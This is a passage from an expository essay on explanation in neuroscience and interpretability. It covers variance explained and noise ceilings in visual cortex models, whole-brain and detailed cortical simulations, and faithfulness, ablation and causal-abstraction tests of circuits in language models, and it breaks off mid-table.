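Two points in the 2005 review fit her reading. First, V1 neurons seem to form a continuum, from cells that match Hubel and Wiesel's description to "complex" cells, which respond to a light or dark bar almost anywhere in their patch. Second, a simple cell is defined as one whose responses follow from its filter, so any cell that the filter fails to predict must be complex. Taken literally, this definition guarantees that neuroscientists understand simple cells. But the ferret results suggest that the pattern is not just an artefact of bars and gratings, since the filter also captured the gist of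 responses to photographs in at least some cells.

### The missing 85 per cent

In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated how much of V1's function remained unexplained. They multiplied the share of V1 neurons that experimenters had adequately studied by the share of those neurons' response variance that models could predict.

To estimate how many neurons had been studied, they counted the ones that experimenters miss. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, lists 5–10% missed because their electrical signals are small, 5–10% because they don't seem to respond to visual stimuli, and 50–60% because they seldom fire. An experimenter who lowers an electrode into the cortex finds neurons by their spikes, so busy neurons turn up too often. The three groups add up to between 60% and 80%. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen and Field took 40% as a generous estimate of the share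 studied. Models predicted 30–40% of the variance in responses to natural scenes, so the explained share was between

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

which leaves 84–88% unexplained.

This calculation counts every unstudied neuron as wholly unexplained. If the models worked equally well on those neurons, the unexplained share would be 60–70%. Later evidence from mice favours the more pessimistic assumption. Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* reports a survey of 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual system, in which fewer than 10% behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably, but to more specialised things than the model allows. The remaining third did not respond reliably to anything the researchers showed the mice.

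Olshausen also thought the models failed in a discouraging way. In the relay station between the eye and the cortex, a simple model predicts nearly every burst of activity, and its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts. In V1, the models missed some bursts and predicted others that didn't happen. One possible reason is that a V1 neuron gets most of its input from other cortical neurons. Even in the layer where signals from the eye arrive, less than 5% of the excitatory input comes from the relay station.

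*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) replied that the critics had tested an outdated model. Experiments with bars and gratings had already shown that the model, with its single filter and threshold, was incomplete. Describing a neuron may take several filters. The neuron's sensitivity also changes with the brightness and contrast of the scene and with recent stimuli, and stimuli outside its patch of the visual field can suppress its response. The models that did badly on natural scenes left out most of these effects, so their failure wasn't evidence of an unknown mechanism.

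Rust and Movshon also objected to building models from natural images, because the features of a natural image tend to occur together. If a neuron fires at a photograph of a tree trunk, it may be responding to the edge, the texture of the bark or the shadow beside it. An experimenter using artificial stimuli can present each feature separately. Rust and Movshon would therefore use artificial stimuli to build a model and natural ones to test it. In the same issue, Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, made the opposing case, noting growing doubts that simple stimuli alone can explain how animals see in real life.

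In their reply, Rust and Movshon say that nobody had found a V1 response to natural stimuli that the fuller model could not account for. This gives the model little support, because they also say that nobody yet knew how to fit it to an individual cell, so nobody could have found such a response. They do show that the missing 85% was not evidence of undiscovered mechanisms, but the known mechanisms might still have been insufficient.

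### The noise ceiling

No model could have predicted all of the variance, because a neuron shown the same picture twice usually fires a different number of spikes each time, and a model that receives only the picture must make the same prediction both times. The noise ceiling is the largest share of the variance that such a model could predict.

Suppose a neuron fires 6 and 22 spikes on two showings of picture A, and 18 and 34 on two showings of picture B. For simplicity, treat these four trials as the neuron's whole behaviour. The average is 20 spikes and the total variance is 100. The best possible model predicts each picture's own average, 14 for A and 26 for B. It is still off by 8 on every trial, so the noise variance is 64. Then

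explainable variance = total variance − noise variance = 100 − 64 = 36,

and the noise ceiling is 36%. A model that predicts 17 for A and 23 for B has a mean squared error of 73, so it explains 27% of the total variance. That sounds poor, but it is 75% of what any model could have explained.

These proportions are realistic. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that the explainable share for single monkey neurons averages 31% in V1 and 32% in V4, a later visual area. Those averages already exclude the noisiest neurons.

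However, allowing for noise doesn't change Olshausen and Field's estimate. In the 2005 review, the best available figure for V1 models during natural vision was about 40% of the explainable variance. Putting that into their calculation again gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which still leaves 84% unexplained.

Researchers can also misread the noise ceiling, which they often estimate by splitting the repeated trials into two halves and correlating them. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) notes that people often take this figure for the highest correlation a model could reach, when it is the largest share of variance a model could explain. If the two halves correlate at 0.64, a perfect model could explain 64% of the variance in one half, which means a correlation of 0.8. Someone who took 0.64 as the maximum correlation would call a model perfect when it explained only 41%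 of the variance.

"Noise" here means any variation in a cell's response between showings of the same picture. Some of it is random, but some may come from the animal's attention or the activity of neighbouring cells. Olshausen cites a study in which ongoing activity in the surrounding population could account for 80% of the variance in one neuron's response. A model that explains 100% of the explainable variance has therefore captured everything the picture contributes, but it could still leave out most of what drives the cell.

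### Deep networks and digital twins

Artificial networks with many layers have since raised the scores considerably. In 2019, *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* used a network trained to label photographs and predicted each monkey neuron's response from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. The first layer predicted 31% of the explainable variance and the fifth predicted 51.6%, while later layers predicted less.

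Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) explained over 70% of the response variance in mouse V1 in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, using recordings of more than 29,000 neurons. These figures come from different animals and stimuli, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement since 2005 is large.

The biggest models are "digital twins", networks trained on an animal's recordings so that researchers can experiment on the network instead of the animal. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained the core of such a model on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. They froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. With an average of 42 minutes of data per recording, the median correlation between predicted and actual neural responses,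 adjusted for noise, was between 0.58 and 0.76. Squaring these correlations gives about 34–58% of the explainable variance, provided the predictions have the right scale.

Wang and colleagues also tested the model on moving dots, drifting stripes and patterned noise, although they had trained all of it only on natural videos. For drifting stripes, the version with the shared core passed a correlation of 0.55 after 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, while a model trained from scratch on that mouse needed more than an hour. Success on these new stimuli is better evidence than a high score on more natural videos, because a model that had merely picked up regularities of natural video would probably have failed. *OmniMouse* (2026) extends the approach to over 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice and beats earlier specialised models on nearly all tasks.

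In one case, predicting more has clearly meant explaining more. Du and colleagues found that two layers were enough to predict responses well, and that they could shrink the second layer without losing accuracy by fitting a separate "minimodel" to each neuron. The minimodels had so few parts that the researchers could trace how a neuron comes to respond to a feature despite changes in the feature's appearance. Similar simplifications worked for monkey V1. The size of a network that predicts well is therefore a poor guide to how complicated the neuron is, which counts somewhat against Chirimuuta's fear that better prediction must reduce understanding.

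Digital twins also let researchers run more tests than a living animal could sit through. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses one to show that a neuron's receptive field can have two parts, one where the image must match a fixed pattern and another where many variants work. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports screening more than a million images per neuron to find what excites each cell and what suppresses it.

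A claim about the twin still needs checking in the animal. The dual-feature study acknowledges that it relies mainly on the model's predictions, and it includes only neurons that the model predicts well. That choice is sensible, but like the old definition of simple cells, it excludes the neurons that don't fit. Twins can also introduce their own biases. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the twin placed neurons' receptive fields closer to the centre of the screen than classical measurements did. This may be a bias in the model or a flaw in the classical method, which assumes that neurons add up their inputs. When the researchers applied the classical method to the twin, the results closely matched those from the animals.

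To explain why V1 works as it does, a network trained on a task such as labelling photographs must match the brain because of what it learned. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) compares trained networks with networks whose weights are still random, using brain scans of people looking at pictures. Which kind matches better can depend on how the researcher normalises the scans, so the ranking is weak evidence about what V1 is for. In one of the two datasets, both kinds reached only 10–15% of a conservative estimate of the noise ceiling.

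### A whole fly brain made of simple neurons

The models described so far predict responses without describing the wiring. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) started from a wiring map of the adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same simple behaviour. Each neuron adds up its inputs, returns towards its resting voltage as charge leaks, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Neurons differ only in which others they connect to, how many synapses they make and whether they excite or inhibit. One free parameter sets the strength of each synapse throughout the brain.

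The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which other neurons became active. They also switched on neurons one type at a time to see which types drove the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. They then used light to activate the same cells in living flies and compared the results. They did similar tests on the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments.

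This strongly supports Levy and Bechtel's view that wiring can explain a good deal without the details of the parts. Real fly neurons differ in shape, ion channels and chemistry, but for these questions the differences mostly didn't matter. The questions were coarse, though, such as whether a cell responds to sugar at all. If most of the cells tested don't respond, a model that always answered "no" would also score well, so the correct positive predictions are more impressive. Predicting a neuron's activity from moment to moment, as a digital twin does, is harder, so its percentage isn't comparable with the fly model's.

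The model fails where the details it omits matter. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so it can't reproduce a signal that works by reducing a neuron's ongoing activity. It also leaves out the direct electrical connections between neurons and the slower chemical signals that change how a circuit works. A hungry fly and a well-fed one have much the same wiring but respond differently to sugar, so the wiring alone can't explain the difference.

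### A detailed piece of rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland instead built a highly detailed model. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Henry Markram and colleagues (2015) simulated about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Each neuron had a realistic branching shape and ion channels described by Hodgkin-Huxley-style equations.

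| | Fly model | Rat cortex model |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Whole brain | A small block of cortex |
| Neurons | Over 125,000 | About 31,000 |
| Kinds of neuron | One, apart from wiring and sign | 207, by shape and electrical behaviour |
| Wiring | Traced from a real brain | Generated by rules from sparse data |
| Main tests | Which cells respond, what the fly does | Patterns of activity in tissue and living animals |

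The simulation reproduced several experimental findings without being adjusted to fit them. At the high calcium levels common in experiments on slices of tissue, the neurons fired together in bursts. At lower levels, closer to those in a living brain, they fired more independently. Some neurons' firing was strongly correlated with the activity of the surrounding population, while others' was only weakly correlated, as in recordings from animals.

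Markram and colleagues listed their model's omissions, including glial cells, direct electrical connections and the changes in synapses that underlie learning. Critics thought the lack of behaviour was a more basic omission. The simulated tissue received no images or touches from a body and had no task at which it could succeed or fail. Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo had argued in *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models* (2014) that large models should be closely tied to behaviour and should let researchers vary the amount of detail. Without comparing versions with different amounts of detail, one can't tell which of the 207 kinds of neuron the results depended on.

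That criticism seems right, and Craver and Kaplan could make it too. By their rule, detail counts in a model's favor when it is relevant to some contrast, but nobody had chosen a contrast for much of the Blue Brain model. The table also shows that a model can be detailed without being well founded. Much of the rat model's wiring came from rules about where branches tend to meet, whereas the fly model's came from an actual brain.

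### Different parameters, same rhythm

Even a detailed model that reproduces its phenomenon may have the wrong details. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They studied a small circuit that drives part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order, over and over. They took 5, 5 and 6 versions of the three model neurons and combined them with 135,000 settings of the synapses between them:

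5 × 5 × 6 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 450,000 of these circuits, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range that real animals show. The successful circuits often differed greatly from each other. A synapse could be strong in one and weak or absent in another, as long as something else made up for it.

The parameters matter a great deal in combination, since 98% of the combinations failed, but no single parameter has to have a particular value. A modeller therefore can't safely measure each parameter in a different animal and use the averages, because the average of several working circuits may not work.

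The differences can also stay hidden until conditions change, so circuits tested only in normal conditions can seem interchangeable. In *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012), Lamont Tang and colleagues in Marder's laboratory warmed the circuits of crabs. Up to about 23°C, the timing of the rhythm was similar across animals. Above that, it varied more between animals, and at extreme temperatures the rhythm broke down.

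### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Nobody has the correct explanation of a brain to compare a model with. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, and treated the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours.

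In their lesion experiment, they removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start. A little under half of the removals had no effect, about as many stopped all three games, and the remaining tenth or so stopped only one or two. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude from this last group that some were. Each is a small part of a general-purpose circuit, such as one for adding numbers, that one game needed in a way that another didn't.

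Jonas and Kording tried other standard methods, including looking for transistors that responded to the brightness of the screen and reducing all the activity to a few shared patterns. They found plenty of structure, but not the organization an engineer would describe. Some of the shared patterns followed the chip's clock, which ticks the same way whatever the chip is computing.

Critics can fairly say that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers design processors to be general-purpose, with few spare parts. Brains, in contrast, have many similar neurons that can partly replace each other, and damage to particular regions causes particular deficits. Neuroscientists also combine methods and test hypotheses instead of running each analysis without a hypothesis.

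A stronger objection is that Jonas and Kording chose the wrong phenomenon to explain. The games are programs stored outside the processor, so it makes little sense to ask which transistor is for Donkey Kong. If they had asked why the chip adds two numbers wrongly after a lesion, the answer would have led them towards the adder. But this objection only partly defends the methods, because knowing that the chip contains an adder gave Jonas and Kording an advantage over neuroscientists. Someone studying an unfamiliar system has to choose a phenomenon before she knows what the parts are for, and nothing in the lesion data indicated that the games were a bad choice.

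### What variance explained can show

Variance explained is most useful as a limit on how much a model's omissions matter. If a model predicts 90% of the explainable variance in a neuron's responses to natural videos, whatever it omits makes little difference to those responses on average. A low score shows that something is missing, if the researcher has allowed for noise and fitted the model properly.

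Carandini and colleagues describe a filter-and-threshold model that explained 81% of the variance in a retinal neuron's responses to a randomly flickering spot of light. They add that its performance would quickly get worse if the experimenter changed almost anything about the stimulus. At higher contrast, for instance, the neuron becomes less sensitive and reacts faster, so the model needs a new filter.

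Models with similar scores can also differ in important ways. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* examines models of human vision tuned on large collections of natural images. Such a model can do well on those images and still misrepresent masking, the way one pattern makes another harder to see. A modified version got the basic trends in masking right and remained competitive on the original images, so only artificial stimuli revealed the difference between the two.

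A low score also does not mean that an explanation is false. Suppose a neuron's response is three times one input plus a second input, and the two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. An exact account of how the second input affects the response will explain only 10% of the response's variance. A doctor would still need that account if a drug blocked the second input.

Predicting the output of an undisturbed system can't show whether a model's parts correspond to the system's parts, as the history of normalization showed. The lobster's rhythm also illustrates this, since hundreds of thousands of different circuits produce it. Shiu and colleagues put the fly model to a harder test by switching on particular neurons in living flies and watching whether the proboscis moved. Interventions like this can expose a wrong mechanism that fits every recording, although the microprocessor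 example shows that even a complete set of lesions can mislead researchers who chose the wrong phenomenon.

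## Ablation experiments on circuits in trained networks

Trained networks have no noise ceiling. A chatbot's answers vary because its software picks at random among the likely next tokens, but the network gives those tokens the same probabilities each time it processes the same text. If a circuit gives a different answer from the full network, the researchers must have left something out of the circuit or described part of it wrongly. Researchers can also test circuits much more strictly than neuroscientists can test accounts of a brain, and circuits that pass the less strict tests often fail the stricter ones.

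### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for indirect object identification in the small version of GPT-2, and later researchers have tested it many times. Given "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model usually continues with "Ann". The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others use this to steer later heads away from "Tom", and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. "Negative name movers" make the names they attend to less likely. "Backup name movers" do the copying if someone ablates the main ones.

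Kevin Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Researchers now usually calculate faithfulness with a formula that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) also use in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) ÷ (full network's score − baseline)

The score here is the average gap between the network's raw scores for the right and wrong names, and the baseline is the gap that remains when everything is ablated. If the gap is 4 for the full network, 3.7 for the circuit and 1 at baseline, the faithfulness is (3.7 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or 90%.

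A complete circuit includes everything the network uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full network. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall equally in both. A circuit without the backup name movers might be very faithful and still fail this test, because removing the main name movers would stop the circuit from working but not the full network. A minimal circuit has no unnecessary heads, so removing any one of them must make a difference, at least once some of the others are gone. Together, completeness and minimality resemble Craver and Kaplan's demand for "all and only" the relevant factors.

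Faithfulness looks like a percentage, but it can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Wu and Barez (2026) give an example in *Query Circuits*, which looks for the circuit behind a network's answer to a single question. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, the full network scored −0.04, slightly favouring wrong answers. It scored −0.16 on a corrupted version of the question, which served as the baseline, and the circuit scored 0.10. The formula gives a faithfulness of 2.15, although the circuit favoured the right answer and the network didn't. Another circuit scored −1.57. Wu and Barez therefore propose

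1 − |full score − circuit's score| ÷ |full score − baseline|,

with any negative result counted as zero. Both of these circuits then score 0. By this measure, circuits with 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on questions from a broad knowledge test, on average.

Some of the extreme scores are harmless. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that they mostly occur on prompts where the full network barely distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, so a small error produces an extreme score.

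### What replaces the ablated parts

The same circuit can get very different faithfulness scores depending on what researchers substitute for the activity of the rest of the network. When Zhang and colleagues retested the 26 heads, faithfulness was 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with "optimal" ablation and 0.644 with resampling. Optimal ablation uses constants chosen to keep the output as close as possible to the full network's. Resampling uses activity from a prompt with other names, which can feed incorrect information to the remaining heads.

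Researchers must also decide which connections to keep when they test a circuit. If a search selects one connection from head A to head B, they can keep only that connection or keep all of A's outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second choice can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Many published scores come from tests that keep all outgoing connections, so they partly measure connections that nobody claimed were in the circuit.

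### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A circuit can be faithful even if the story about what its parts do is wrong. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which checks the story as well as the parts. It has two conditions:

1. If the explanation gives two activations the same meaning, researchers can swap them without affecting performance.
2. If the explanation calls a part irrelevant, researchers can give it any value that it takes on ordinary text.

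Suppose we explain a neuron as signaling "this variable is a string" whenever its activation is above 1. Changing the activation from 1.2 to 5 should then leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the size of the activation carries information that the explanation leaves out. Mean ablation is a weak version of this test because it tries only one value for each supposedly irrelevant part.

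In causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, researchers start instead from a proposed algorithm and test whether the network's internal states correspond to the algorithm's. Their main tool is the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third, with the intermediate sum stored in a certain group of neurons. She runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, records those neurons' activations, and inserts them into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If she is right, the network should now output 12, the sum of 4, 5 and 3. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

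Such swaps can show that an account has the steps wrong even though it predicts every ordinary output, as with the rival account of the network that returns the larger of two numbers.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Circuits in ordinary networks are hard to read partly because nearly every neuron is connected to every neuron in the next layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

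The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it well when every other part was fixed at its average activity. The parts were individual neurons and single channels within attention heads. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

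In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as a value, and this tells the model which mark to produce.

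This account has almost no filler terms in Craver's sense, since a few known weights account for each step. It does contain an idealization, because the researchers treat the head's query as constant though it varies slightly. When they tested this by fixing the query, the model's loss on ordinary code rose by less than a fifth as much as it did under a zero ablation.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over the text so far. A later head applies a threshold to this average, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is high enough.

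The model counts opening brackets by averaging over tokens, which is unreliable, so the researchers could predict when it would fail. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the model closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model uses only one closing bracket. As predicted, the real model failed on long nested lists, even with nothing ablated. It also made the opposite error, closing a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained a stray opening bracket.

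Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is some evidence that they count in a similar way, though a model could lose track of a long list for other reasons. The prediction about the sparse model is stronger evidence, because it concerned inputs unlike those the researchers used to find the circuit. Craver thinks knowledge of a mechanism provides this kind of control.

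Gao and colleagues nevertheless say that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. To check the first condition, they allowed each part only two values, roughly "on" and "off". This worked for some tasks but not others. The second condition was also much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural average should usually make a circuit look worse.

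They also argue that it finds parts which swapping activations between paired prompts would miss. In one task, the model must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them doesn't disturb the parts that keep track of the name. Those parts don't explain why the model answered "set" rather than "string", but the model needs them to do the task. Craver and Kaplan's point about contrasts therefore applies to ablation too, since the choice of replacement prompt determines which contrast a circuit explains.

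These are favourable cases, because the team chose three circuits that looked simple. Interpreting each one by hand took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

### A circuit that outperforms the full network

Gao and Gao (2026) studied ordinary dense models in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave a model a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They traced how Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, labels the new sentence. About twenty "writer" heads store each sentence's class at its label. About ninety "reader" heads find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. Two dozen "brake" heads make the model less likely to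 output whichever label came last.

To test the account, they kept the circuit's heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the last position, where the model answers. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of zero means the model gives both labels the same probability. The table gives the margins under resampling ablation, calculated from the differences they report.

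| Heads kept | Margin, labels like "foo" | Margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Random set, about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 79 heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. Dividing the circuit's margin by the full network's gives 49% for the first kind of label and 59% for the second. The faithfulness formula, which subtracts the margin with no heads kept, gives 59% and 51%. All of these figures are far higher than those for a random set of heads, so the heads in the circuit do matter to the margin.

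The larger circuit adds heads that Gao and Gao found using meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". Its margin is more than double the full network's, and its faithfulness is about 230%, because many of the heads still missing lower the margin. Gao and Gao take this result to show that the circuit is complete within the layers that contribute most. The result does show that these heads are enough to produce the right label, but a circuit with a much larger margin than the network's hasn't reproduced the network's behaviour. The missing heads that lower the margin are part of the explanation of why the network's margin is smaller.

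The test also ablates only at the last position, so the full network still carries out the earlier steps of reading the examples and storing their classes. The evidence for how it does that comes from separate experiments, in which the researchers moved activations between prompts.

No single reader head matters much. Ablating the most important one removes 0.09 of the margin, while ablating twenty together removes 0.74. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. Amplifying the outputs of three readers didn't make up for the loss of seventeen others, so the readers aren't just copies of each other.

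The account also generalized imperfectly beyond the conditions in which the researchers developed it. Using prompts with twelve examples, they fitted a formula for how much attention each reader head gives to matching labels. The formula worked fairly well with one example per class, but with eighteen examples it overestimated the attention of more than 90% of the heads.

### Reproducing the network's mistakes

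An explanation of a network's behaviour should cover its mistakes as well as its successes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the 26-head circuit does this, using 100,000 Ann-and-Tom prompts. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of them. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the model's other errors, the circuit gave the right name. Because the model's errors were rare, the circuit still agreed with it on nearly 99% of all prompts.

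Three circuits found by automated methods did little better, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. The methods were designed to find circuits that matched the model's outputs, right or wrong, so the low rates weren't simply the result of rewarding correct answers.

The rarity of errors explains only part of the gap. On a set of hard science questions, wrong answers made up 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in one of Google's Gemma models, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Errors may also be harder to preserve because models tend to choose them by a small margin, which a small disturbance can reverse. Comparing right and wrong answers with equal margins narrowed several of the gaps on the science questions, but in the name task the circuits still did worse on errors. One exception to the pattern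 is a circuit for completing the documentation of computer code, which reproduced errors and right answers at similar but fairly low rates (69% and 66%).

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. They restored 63 further outputs, each from one head at one position. On a new set of 26,000 prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind typically raised the share of errors reproduced to 29%, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name raised it to 20%.

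Some of the restored heads carried information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced what these heads read from the object's position with what they read when the object was "snack", the circuit again produced the right name in 107 of the 137 newly explained errors. The object doesn't affect which name is correct, so an account of how the model succeeds can reasonably leave it out, but it helps explain why the model sometimes fails. A developer who used the original circuit to diagnose those failures would usually find that it gave the correct name.

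### Different circuits for the same task

Repeating a circuit search with a different sample of prompts can produce a different circuit. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same collection and compared pairs of the resulting circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in either. A better way of scoring connections made the circuits at least as similar as the standard method did, and often more similar, so some of the variation comes from the search rather than the network.

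Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for a subject-verb agreement task fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network uses different circuits for different wordings, and that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because the task can be worded in endless ways. They found no strong evidence that the weight-sparse models avoid this problem. Circuits for different wordings did overlap more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

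Bayat Makou and colleagues urge caution about inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. They extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five models in the Pythia family, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, although the circuits looked specialised for common or rare words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that internal states for common and rare words could replace each other.

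The tests could have detected a real difference. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the tests correctly found two mechanisms.

The two results are compatible, since wording may affect a network's computation more than word frequency does. But low overlap is weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence would be a circuit that was found with one wording and fails on another. Wu and colleagues give one such example, in which an intervention based on one sentence's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones in another sentence. Testing this systematically would show how common the problem is.

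### Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

In these cases, the circuits may differ while the explanation stays the same. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that contradict each other, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

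The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that did the task perfectly on their own. For each, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logical steps that was consistent with their activations. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000, and most were incompatible with one another. Interchange interventions didn't single out one explanation either. The researchers used them to test two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, at a combined total of 159 places in the network.

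As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations for a network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These networks are an extreme case in that two explanations could disagree in only four situations, since the two inputs are each 0 or 1, apart from some added noise. A language model can receive a vast number of different texts, which gives researchers more chances to rule explanations out. Still, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to show why.

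They also consider whether it matters that more than one explanation fits. If an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, perhaps it needn't be the only one. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply works as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions in every case of interest. Two explanations that have matched on every test so far may still give different predictions for a new input, and then it matters which is right. Williams and colleagues' pluralism about how to divide a network doesn't remove the difficulty either, since many of these explanations assign different roles to the same neuron.

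Sun and Toneva (2026) respond differently in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They test whether two networks work in the same way without specifying how either one works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, the two resemblances should be about equally close.

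Among networks built to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, the average similarity score was 0.43 between those that used different sorting methods, but 0.01 between those that sorted and those that counted. On the Ann-and-Tom task, GPT-2 models resembled each other, as did Pythia models, but the two families had little in common, as earlier circuit studies had found.

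If a small model and a large one work in the same way, researchers could study the small one instead. But the method doesn't show which of several explanations is correct. For the language models, the researchers also relied on published circuits to decide which parts were safe to alter, so a mistake in those circuits could affect the result.

### What 90 per cent faithfulness leaves out

Faithfulness compares two average scores and doesn't measure what share of the mechanism a circuit contains. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how much faithfulness and that share can differ. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, which also exposes a model to small disturbances chosen to do the most damage. Both got more than 99% of the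 Ann-and-Tom prompts right. The table gives the number of connections, out of 32,491, that a circuit needed to reach each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
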